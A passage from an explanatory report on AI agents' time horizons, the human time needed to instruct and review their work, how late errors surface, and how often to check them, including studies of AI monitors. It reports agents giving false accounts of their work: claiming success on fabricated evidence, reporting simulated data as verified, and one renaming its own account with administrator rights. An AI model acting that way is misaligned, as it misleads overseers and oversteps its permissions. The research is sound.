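METR has very few long tasks, and it has timed people on even fewer. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, only five had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks relied on an expert's estimate. If the estimates for long tasks are double the true times, a reported 40-hour horizon should be 20 hours. The growth rate would stay the same if estimates were too high by the same factor at every task length. But if people overestimate longer tasks by a larger factor, the horizon will appear to grow faster than it does.

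The shortage of hard tasks also makes the newest results imprecise. *How to game the METR plot* argued that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, was too wide for reliable conclusions. The tasks added in January narrowed it, but the next model was already close to the limit of what the new set could measure. Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update were meant to raise that limit.

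Nguyen and Fithian tested whether human time is a good scale for difficulty. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible one, shared by all 26 AI systems, and their version predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 of their measures. The flexible line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks across that range were about equally hard for AI systems. Outside that range, it was close to straight. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

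This weakens the evidence from older models, whose horizons passed through the flat stretch. It affects the recent trend less, because current models' horizons are well above 30 minutes, and the two statisticians don't dispute that growth has been exponential. But the flat stretch makes 99% horizons even less certain. Several of the estimates for GPT-6 Astra fall in or near it, where a small change in ability could move the horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

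Growth has been exponential so far, but *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four growth curves that fit the January data about equally well and then diverge strongly. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. One possible reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. As tasks get longer, the average success rate across all tasks of a given length falls more gradually than the success rate on tasks of typical difficulty. Someone who wants 80% of a mixed batch to succeed therefore has to delegate shorter tasks than someone whose tasks are all of typical difficulty.

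Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success in understanding video, and a later study that found the same across a broad range of paid work. In those fields, knowing that a job takes a person six hours does little to help decide whether to delegate it. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even for research inside AI companies, real horizons are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's tests suggest.

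Automatic scoring also passes work that people would reject. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real programming problems. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of their projects' conventions. METR also found that its agents did substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

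If reviewers rejected half of all passing results at every task length, no task would have more than a 50% chance of acceptance, so there would be no 80% horizon. The task length at which a quarter of results are acceptable would still double as fast as before. How much the rejections reduce the work done per human hour depends on why the reviewers objected. A badly named function takes a minute to fix, but a design that doesn't fit the rest of the program may mean starting again.

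## The human time that longer tasks need for instruction and review

Longer tasks increase the machine work done per human hour only if the time people spend on instructions, questions and review grows more slowly than the machine work. Instruction time depends mostly on how many decisions the person has to make, and review time depends mostly on how hard it is to find a mistake in the result.

### Choices that an instruction leaves open

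Every instruction leaves some choices open, and a longer task contains more of them. As an invented example, suppose each hour of work contains 20 choices that the instruction doesn't settle, and the agent guesses what the person wants 95% of the time. A one-hour task then contains about one wrong guess, and a 40-hour task about 40. If the agent asked about all 800 choices in the longer task and each answer took a minute, the person would spend more than 13 hours answering. The person could instead write a longer instruction at the start, or let the agent guess and look for the wrong guesses afterwards.

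A longer instruction helps only with choices the person can foresee. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes if it visited four times a year. Ticket prices depended on the day and on whether the visitors lived in Washington State, and the instruction mentioned neither. The agent assumed that the family lived outside the state, and only two participants noticed. Three noticed that prices varied by day. One of them wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices.

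Several participants also changed their goals once they saw a result, for example by adding dishes to a food order after seeing the menu. They liked the agent's questions and wanted more of them, preferably all in one interruption. But an agent can't ask all its questions at the start, because some choices appear only when it runs into an obstacle.

A person can sometimes settle many choices with one instruction, such as telling a coding agent to follow the existing code's conventions. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, accepts that such instructions could cut human effort by a large factor, but expects the effort to keep growing almost in proportion to the task's length. An agent that learned the person's preferences as it worked could do better. If the share of choices it needed help with fell in inverse proportion to the number it had already made, instruction time would grow only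 with the logarithm of the task's length. Going from 100 choices to 1,000 would then take no more extra instruction than going from 10 to 100. Liang thinks that if the paper's model is wrong, this kind of learning is the most likely reason.

As agents get better at guessing people's choices, review takes up a larger share of the human time. In one of Liang's simulations, specifying a choice takes one unit of effort and checking it takes 0.05. An agent that infers 90% of choices correctly requires about 0.15 units of human effort per choice, and one that infers 99% requires 0.06. The person specifies only a tenth as many choices with the better agent, but total effort falls by a factor of only 2.5 because checking each choice takes the same effort as before.

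### Why some results are quick to check

A mathematician doesn't have to read a proof written in a language that a computer can check. The computer checks every step, whether there are a hundred or a million, and the mathematician only has to confirm that the theorem and its definitions match what was intended. Review time then depends on the length of the statement, which may be a few lines.

Some software is almost as easy to check. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests coding agents on 20 projects that would each take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. Thirteen of the projects involve copying an existing library or product, so the copy's behavior can be checked against the original's. Other checks measure performance, and an AI system tests some of the product copies by operating the interface as a user would. Once these checks exist, a 400-hour project needs little more human review than a 40-hour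 one. But somebody has to write them, so a company that needs new tests for every project moves part of the human time from the end of the task to the beginning.

Other results take nearly as long to check as to produce. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) gives the example of an agent's literature summary, which a researcher can check only by going back to the original papers. People who receive code or a derivation also have to work out reasoning that they would have come to understand by writing it themselves. The paper argues that this problem gets worse as tasks become more complex, but it doesn't measure the effect.

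The length of a result is a poor guide to how long it takes to check, because even a single sentence may require a new experiment. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time also depends on how new the claim is, what evidence is available, how much the reviewer knows and what would happen if the claim were wrong. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people can verify more machine work if they become more skilled or if they can see sooner whether the work succeeded.

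Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives how long a person should spend checking. Let q be the chance that a result contains a defect. Finding a defect takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and dealing with it later takes c minutes if nobody finds it. If a steady search is equally likely to turn up the defect in any minute, the checking time V that minimises the expected total is

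V = κ · ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

When q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves, so V is zero. With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. A result with a 10% chance of a defect then warrants about 12 minutes of checking, and one with a 1% chance warrants less than a minute.

Lijo's example has tasks of one size, but the formula can also be used to estimate how checking time changes as tasks get longer. Suppose a task becomes five times as long, and a defect in it takes five times as long to find, to repair and to deal with later. If errors enter at a constant rate, the chance of a defect rises from 10% to 41%, and the best checking time rises from 12 minutes to 97, about eight times as long. If good tests or clear references keep the time to find a defect at 5 minutes, the best checking time is 27 minutes. So review time can grow faster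 or more slowly than the work, depending on whether defects are harder to find in longer results. The formula assumes that a result has at most one serious defect, which is less realistic for a week's work than for an hour's.

Review already limits the gain on ordinary professional tasks. GDPval, an OpenAI test based on such tasks, estimates the time saved when an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Lijo calculates that review time alone would cap GPT-5's speed-up at 3.6 times, which means checking takes more than a quarter of the time the expert would need to do the whole task. GDPval's own estimate, which includes the time spent redoing failures, is a speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times. A more accurate model would bring the speed-up closer to 3.6 times, but exceeding that would require faster checking.

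### How well people find errors

People can spend several minutes checking a short task and still miss an error. In the aquarium task, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. Six times the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it instead, and participants noticed only three of these estimates.

In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising what an agent had done, to make checking easier. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they spent 525 seconds per answer with the list instead of 391. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

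In the final study, 12 new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of them wrong. For four tasks they had the usual record of actions and screenshots, and for the other four a new interface added a list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. With the new interface, average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds and accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but with so few people these differences could easily be due to chance. The clearest effect was that participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

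Longer tasks are harder to review because the full record grows with the run, while a short summary can hide a mistake in a single step. Better displays may help. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants judged finished runs correctly more often from a view of the workflow than from a chat log. The workflow view also let them rerun a step and compare its result with the final output.

Even in software, automatic tests leave some of the review to people. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed, without being told who or what had written them. They also approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and the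 figure of one half is adjusted for that strictness.

Besides poor style, the maintainers found code that broke something else or didn't fix the problem. The models' time horizons were also shorter when based on the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 minutes.

The study covers five models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects better prompting would solve many of the problems. The changes were also small, with the human-written versions averaging about 17 lines.

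Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. People may therefore have to look at some of the failures too.

### Reviewing only part of the work

People can save time by reviewing only the results most likely to be wrong, if they have a way to identify them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 audits of hospital records. A typical audit asked whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts above a confidence threshold counted as final, and the rest would go to a clinician. The researchers set the threshold using half the cases and used the other half to test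 whether the combined process was reliably at least 76% accurate.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5% of cases, but to meet the target GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how informative the stated confidence was. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could meet the target only if every case was reviewed.

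Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would correctly judge 90% of the cases sent to them, but no clinicians took part. The exact share of cases sent for review also depends on which thresholds a system's confidence values allow. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and more informative confidence values, but it needed review for 62% of cases, compared with 34% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

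Partial review also leaves many errors in place. The published figures imply that about one in six unreviewed Sonnet 5 verdicts is wrong. When the researchers raised the target to 85%, every system needed review on more than 90% of cases.

In a single long task, the person needs to know which of the agent's many decisions to look at. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether AI monitors can pick them out. It has three parts, with 100 cases in each:

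- **Missing requirements.** The researchers deleted 484 requirements from software specifications. The monitor has to find behaviour in the program that the specification no longer settles, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- **Hidden changes.** The researchers made 500 changes that caused programs to depart from their specifications but still pass their existing tests. The monitor has to find each change and explain it.
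- **Real sessions.** The monitor reads the record of a coding session up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had decided. It has to identify that decision and the evidence for it.

In the real sessions, eight AI models working from the raw record found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. Sun and colleagues raised this range to between 37% and 61% by organising the record before the monitor read it. They grouped each request with what the agent did and reported back, and linked everything to the original text.

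Averaged over three models, monitors found correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Organising the record raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. Even then, a person who relied on the monitor would get no correct evidence in almost half of those sessions. The benchmark scores the monitors' answers and doesn't measure how much time they save people.

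### When machines do the checking

Machines can also do much of the review, as they already do with tests and computer-checked proofs. AI reviewers extend this to results that have no exact test. Longer tasks still give them more to review, but this takes computing time instead of human time, so it doesn't count against the throughput cap.

However, an AI reviewer isn't necessarily thorough. Lijo had an AI model review AI-written briefs, each with nine figures to compare with company filings. When the reviewer was told the writer's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs.

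Layers of review can concentrate effort on difficult cases. In Kim, Jeong and colleagues' *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), AI agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. The lower tiers assess each case and pass complex or risky ones upwards, in some cases to a human clinician. The system beat the other methods on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and using more capable models in the early tiers improved the results. One likely reason is that later tiers never receive the cases that the first tier wrongly treats as simple.

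In a separate test on medical triage, clinicians' feedback still raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60%. The agents often requested human help even when their confidence was high, usually because they had rated the case as high-risk. The READY policy would have accepted such cases without review, because it is based only on confidence, not on how much harm an error would do.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) describes the longest run with this kind of review. An agent spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning, while a person checked in once a day. Before the agent ran an experiment or recorded a conclusion, a separate AI session read the plan and the evidence and looked for flaws. This reviewer couldn't see the earlier conversation, so it couldn't simply carry on the agent's reasoning.

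Thirty reviews produced seven critical findings. One review found that a model could satisfy the automatic scoring without solving the task. Another found that a planned rule for stopping an experiment would have compared one method with a temporary dip in the other. Over roughly 40 experiments, the agent referred 25 matters to the person, and nine decisions were for the person alone.

The run shows that one visit a day can be enough over ten days of work, at least when the correct answer is already known. It was a single run, and the published tally counts referrals and decisions but not the minutes the person spent.

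People still have to decide what the checks should test. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is worth proving, and passing a test suite doesn't show that users want the feature. Some choices also depend on preferences that only the person has. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a plan named two measures of success, accuracy and recall, without saying which mattered more. The monitor detected the gap, and the user had to decide which to prioritize.

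People also need to find out how far they can trust the checkers. In Lijo's example, a person can stop checking once the error rate falls below 0.85%. To be 95% confident of that, they would have to check 352 results of the same kind and find no errors. That is practical for short reports, but for week-long projects they would have to carefully check 352 weeks of work, nearly seven years' worth, before the saving began.

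### Errors that the worker and the reviewer both miss

A second reviewer adds much less if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose 10% of an agent's results contain an error and each reviewer misses one error in five. One reviewer reduces the share of results with errors to 2%. A second reviewer that misses errors independently of the first reduces it to 0.4%, but one that misses exactly the same errors leaves it at 2%.

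A person who doesn't know about the shared blind spot may also wrongly assume that the two reviewers are independent and stop checking too early. With Lijo's example values, an error rate of 0.4% is low enough to stop checking, but 2% is not.

Two copies of one model are likely to share some blind spots, because they learned from the same data. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, see a similar risk in how developers train and test agents for long tasks. If the training signals and the tests share assumptions about what counts as progress, the tests may not reveal that an assumption is wrong. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, recommend checking the state of the world against the goal rather than asking the same model whether it succeeded. For a billing repair, that means running real invoices through the system instead of reading the agent's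 report.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers judged that measures such as independent reviewers who read the unused evidence could have addressed most of the failures, but they didn't test this. An AI model, Claude, did the classification, so the study itself relies on machine review.

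### Where human time grows more slowly than the work

Review time appears to grow most slowly when an automatic check covers everything the person cares about. Computer-checked proofs come closest to this, followed by copies of existing software and projects with a measurable target. In the Salesforce run, for example, the agent cut the time for one training step from 958 to 180 seconds, which a person can check by reading one number. Large batches of similar cases can also need little human time if the person accepts some errors in the unreviewed results.

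Even then, instruction time may keep growing. Liang notes that an agent can learn from a test that its answer is wrong without learning what the person wanted. Total human time therefore grows slowly only if the person can also state the goal briefly, as with "make this run faster without changing the output". For research summaries, product strategy and code that other people must maintain, review time probably grows roughly in proportion to the amount of work, and it could grow faster if errors become harder to find.

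None of these studies timed the same people reviewing the same kind of work at different lengths. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants averaged about four to nine minutes per check, depending on the study and the display. METR's maintainers reviewed small changes, and READY counted cases instead of minutes. SWE-Marathon has tasks of up to 400 hours, but software checks the work. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves, but the report doesn't include those times.

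Company figures don't show how much review each extra hour of machine work requires, and for tasks of a day or a week the amount is still a guess. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week, but notes that this number doesn't measure how closely people review the changes.

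## Why errors found late cost more, and how often to check

Suppose an agent takes on 40 hours of work to replace a company's billing system, and in the second hour it assumes that every stored amount is in dollars, though some customers pay in euros. The agent converts the old records on that assumption, builds the invoicing code on the converted records, and writes tests that expect the wrong currency, so the tests pass. In hour 30 someone notices a German customer's invoice in dollars. A programmer then has to trace the error back through 28 hours of work to that assumption.

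*Detection delay* is the work or time between an error entering a run and someone or something noticing it. Because of this delay, the company throws away the machine work that rests on the error, a person spends time finding the cause, and the system may already have done something outside the project that nobody can undo, such as charging customers the wrong amount.

The discarded work may be the smallest of the three losses. At the speed and price of the earlier billing repair, the agent could redo 28 hours of work in 2 hours 20 minutes for $28. But the programmer might need a day to find the cause, and a customer who has paid the wrong amount might leave.

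### How long errors stay hidden

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 1,794 runs of coding agents, 1,184 of which failed. The agents worked on command-line tasks and used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI model drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run and decided the final labels.

The median failed run had 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the error that decided the outcome had occurred by step 7. By about step 12, half had reached a point after which the researchers saw no correct recovery. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In 39% of the failed runs, the error left no step in which to recover, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

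In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to move into a project's folder and build a website there. Its command to change folders failed at step 2 without printing an error. GPT-5 continued as if the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to add the site to the project's history.

Errors also surfaced late in the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run and surfaced after a further 67% of the run. In a 40-hour task, an error following those proportions would enter after about 7 hours and surface after about 34. The proportions may not hold for tasks that long, since many of the runs were short and the median delay was only 5.5 steps. Claude annotated the runs, but in 59% of the 88, the decisive mistake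 that humans labeled separately was within one step of where Claude marked the start of the error.

These figures probably overstate the delay of a typical error, because they come only from runs that failed. Of the successful coding runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent recovered from, typically within five steps. Agents saw signs of error about equally often in successful and failed runs, but they responded to at least one sign in time in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

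Most of the multi-agent runs also contained evidence against the error that no agent acted on. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One noted that its distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified. In 34 runs the agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or replanning, but never fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same mistaken belief.

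A separate monitor may not help much. Zhao, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each had passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the runs past that point when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the point of no return.

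### Finding the cause and undoing the damage

Agents often make diagnosis harder by continuing to work after the point of no return. Only 18% of the failed coding runs stopped soon after it. In another 24%, the agent noticed that something was wrong but spent a median of 21 more steps repairing the wrong thing. Those repairs made up 39% of all the steps that agents wasted after that point, and they leave a person with more changes to sort through.

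Even tools built for diagnosis have trouble with early errors. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a system that searches failed coding runs for the step where the decisive error entered. With different underlying models, it found the right step in 54% to 57% of runs when the error was near the middle, but in only 19% to 26% when it was in the first fifth. Of the wrong guesses, 81% were too late, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. An early error is often in a plan and has no visible effect at first. The tool therefore picks the later step where the plan first causes visible damage, and a programmer who repairs that step leaves the original error in place.

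The agent's own report may mislead the programmer too. In 26% of the failed coding runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point of no return. A pass-or-fail test at the end would expose many of these claims but wouldn't locate the error. Across the research they surveyed, Chen and colleagues found that a single verdict on the outcome becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

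All these studies measure delay in steps. None timed how long people take to trace errors, so we still don't know how quickly that time grows with the delay.

Some outside effects are permanent even if someone notices them immediately. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's original name.

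Returning an agent to an earlier saved state can even add to the damage. If the agent has made a payment since that state was saved, it has no record of the payment after going back and may pay again. Payment services can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but the agent writes a new request each time, so the second may not match the first.

The two studies of failed runs provide little evidence of how common such damage is, because in 92 of the multi-agent runs no action touched a shared or outside system, and the coding agents worked in isolated environments.

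### How far apart to place the checks

Frequent checks shorten the delay before an error is found, but each one takes time. Operators of large computers have long faced the same choice, because a computer that fails loses all the work done since its last save. A *checkpoint* is a planned point where the work stops or the system saves it, so that someone can check it and redo it from there if it is wrong. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out how far apart checkpoints should be.

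Let C be the time that one check takes, λ the failure rate in errors per hour of work, and T the hours of work between checks. Checking adds C/T hours to each hour of work. An error that shows at once strikes halfway through the interval on average and costs T/2 hours, so errors add λT/2. The total extra time per hour of work is

C/T + λT/2

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

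T = √(2C/λ)

Young's example was an IBM computer that ran for almost 15 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save its work. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes. Daly later showed in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006) that a slow restart adds to the time lost in each failure but doesn't change the best interval.

Other errors show only at the next check. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, analysed these *silent errors*, which cost the whole interval instead of half of it. Errors then add λT, and the best interval is

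T = √(C/λ)

Suppose a check takes 24 minutes and an agent makes one task-ruining error per 20 hours of work. (Under the half-life model, its 50% horizon is about 14 hours.) The best interval between checks is 4 hours if errors show up immediately and 2.8 hours if they show up only at the check. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, with one error per 80 hours, both intervals only double.

The best interval grows even more slowly with reliability if the loss rises faster than the delay. This could happen if each new piece of work connects to all the earlier ones and a person has to examine the connections. Suppose an error wastes T²/4 hours, so that doubling the interval quadruples the loss. The total becomes C/T + λT²/4, and the best interval is the cube root of 2C/λ. Doubling the interval would then require an agent eight times as reliable.

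| Loss from an error | Best interval, one error per 20 hours | Best interval, one error per 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half the interval (errors show at once) | 4 h | 8 h |
| The whole interval (errors show only at the check) | 2.8 h | 5.7 h |
| Grows with the square of the interval | 2.5 h | 4 h |

If people delegate longer tasks as agents become more reliable, each task will need more checks. If errors show at once, a 20-hour task with one error per 20 hours needs five checks, and an 80-hour task with one error per 80 hours needs ten. If each check is one human decision, a fourfold gain in reliability only doubles the machine work per decision, from four hours to eight.

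The exact interval matters less than it may seem from these figures. In the example with one error per 20 hours that is visible at once, checking every 4 hours adds 20% to the work, while checking every 2 or every 8 hours adds 25%. Misjudging the failure rate by a factor of four changes the chosen interval by a factor of two, so it adds only 5 percentage points.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a similar rule for AI agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. Using separate data, they correctly forecast the best interval between checks at every price of checking they tried. But a program checked the work, so the result is weak evidence about checks that need human judgement.

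### Where AI runs differ from failing computers

The formulas count an hour of checking the same as an hour of lost work. That was accurate for Young's computer, because the same machine did the checking and redid the lost work. With an AI agent, checking often takes a person's time, while redoing the work takes only computer time.

Suppose an agent makes one error per 20 hours of work on a 40-hour task. Errors show only when a programmer checks the work, which takes 24 minutes however much there is to check. If the programmer checks each fourteenth of the task as it is finished, and the agent redoes any part that fails, the task takes an average of 46 hours of machine work and 6.5 hours of checking. If the programmer checks only at the end, and the agent starts over after each failure, the averages are 296 hours of machine work and 3 hours of checking. At a dollar per hour of machine work,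 checking only at the end costs $250 more in computing and saves three and a half hours of the programmer's time. So when machine work is cheap, the risk of losing it is a weak reason to check often.

But this comparison assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a task usually all succeed or all fail. According to Wang and colleagues, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. Young also assumed that failures are random, but acknowledged that real ones come in clusters because people often wrongly believe they have fixed the cause.

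If starting again doesn't help, a person has to find the cause, and the time this takes then determines how often to check. Suppose diagnosis takes 15 minutes of human time for each hour of work since the last check, and redoing the work takes none. If a check takes 24 minutes and there is one error per 20 hours of work, the person should check every 5.7 hours. Checks and diagnosis then take 8.5 minutes per hour of work, which limits the person to about seven hours of machine work per human hour. With one error per 80 hours, the interval doubles to 11.3 hours and the limit to about 14, so, as before, a fourfold gain in reliability only doubles output.

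Checks also take longer when there is more work to look at. If a check takes a fixed time plus some minutes for each hour of work, only the fixed part affects the best interval, because the other minutes add up to the same total however often the person checks. If the fixed part is 6 minutes, the intervals of 4 and 2.8 hours shrink to 2 and 1.4 hours. If there is no fixed part, the person loses nothing by checking continuously. In practice there is always a fixed part, since people need time to get back into a task.

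The failure rate may not be constant either. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues explain in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024) that when failures are concentrated early in a run, the intervals between checkpoints should start short and lengthen. The early errors in both studies of AI runs seem to fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for it, because in a long enough run the first fatal error usually comes early even at a constant rate.

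The simple formulas stop working at very high failure rates. They broke down completely when Daly simulated a computer that failed every 15 minutes on average and took five minutes to save its work. An agent that makes a serious error every hour or two, on work that takes half a day to review, is in a similar position and needs shorter tasks or a quicker way to check them.

### Saved states and automatic checks

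Saved states mainly reduce discarded work. Copying an agent's files takes seconds, so the system can save far more often than a person checks. When a check fails, the person or a program can test the middle save, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on. With 16 saves, this takes about four tests instead of up to 16, which also reduces diagnosis time. This search works only if the test can distinguish a good state from a bad one, and an error in an early plan may not be visible in any saved file.

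Late detection can also spoil the saves, because any copy saved between an error and its detection contains the error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a computer that runs for ten days, makes an error about every nine hours, takes an average of 18 minutes to detect it, and keeps only its last three saves. When each save takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing every good save is 1 in 2,617. When each save takes one minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes and the chance rises to one half, because three saves now cover much less time. An agent's errors can stay hidden for most of a run, so the system should keep saves from the whole run, not just the latest few.

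An agent that returns to an earlier state also needs to remember why. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's surroundings and conversation before each action. An AI reviewer checks the run when the agent asks for help or after a set number of steps, and checks again sooner if the run looks doubtful. If the run has gone wrong, the system returns to the latest saved state that avoids the problem. It keeps notes on what the agent learned but drops claims about the current situation that are no longer true.

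This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods. The method also reduces discarded work and moves some diagnosis from people to machines. The notes might help with faults in a plan, which an agent would otherwise repeat, but Yu and colleagues didn't test the method on the runs that Wang's group studied. The method can restore only what it has saved, so it can't undo outside effects.

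Automatic checks between human ones reduce both discarded work and diagnosis time. Suppose tests after each hour of work catch 80% of errors, and the agent repairs those by itself. The person then deals with one error per 100 hours instead of one per 20, and the best interval between human checks for silent errors rises from 2.8 to 6.3 hours. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that quick checks are useful even if they miss some errors, and that the best ones have the most accuracy for the time they take. But the billing agent's tests would have caught nothing, because they contained the same mistake as its code.

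### Test environments, undo and stops

A test environment mainly limits outside effects. If the billing agent works on a copy of the system with invented customers, it can send a thousand wrong invoices without charging anyone. The agent can also run the whole process early, which may expose the currency error in hour 5 instead of hour 30 and so reduce the other two costs. But the copy has to resemble the real system. If all the invented customers pay in dollars, the error will stay hidden until the company starts using the new system.

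Being able to undo an action also limits its outside effects, but only if someone finds the error in time. A company might hold outgoing invoices for an hour so that staff can cancel them, but this doesn't help if the error surfaces the next day. Keeping the old database for a month allows for a much longer delay. For some actions, the closest substitute is compensation, such as a refund, which returns the customer's money but may not restore their trust. None of these measures helps the programmer find the cause faster.

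People can also check before steps that are hard to reverse, instead of at fixed intervals. The billing project may have only three such steps: converting the live records, sending the first invoices and deleting the old database. Three 24-minute checks take 1.2 hours, compared with 5.6 hours for 14 checks at fixed intervals. At each check, the person can concentrate on the next step, for example by reading a sample of the invoices before the agent sends them.

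These stops do less to reduce the other two costs. If the first hard-to-reverse step comes in hour 30, an error from hour 2 can still ruin 28 hours of work. An extra stop after the agent makes its plan would help. In 37 of the 88 multi-agent runs with numbered steps, the error entered before the step that human labellers called decisive, usually because a wrong assumption was already in the plan or the list of facts. A plan is also short, so a person can read it quickly.

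Pausing before irreversible steps works only if the system can recognise those steps. Deleting a database is an obvious one, but renaming an account may look harmless to the agent. Limiting the agent's permissions is more dependable than relying on its judgement, because an agent without administrator rights cannot rename the account at all. Before relaxing such limits, people need to know which of the agent's actions they could reverse.

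## What usage data show about machine work per human decision

People tend to loosen their control over an agent as they get used to it, and AI companies can see this in their own records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from customers' own systems and from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The records cover how long agents run, what people approve and how often they step in, but not how many hours people spent reading and checking. They are therefore better evidence about work per decision than per human hour.

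### How long agents run before they stop

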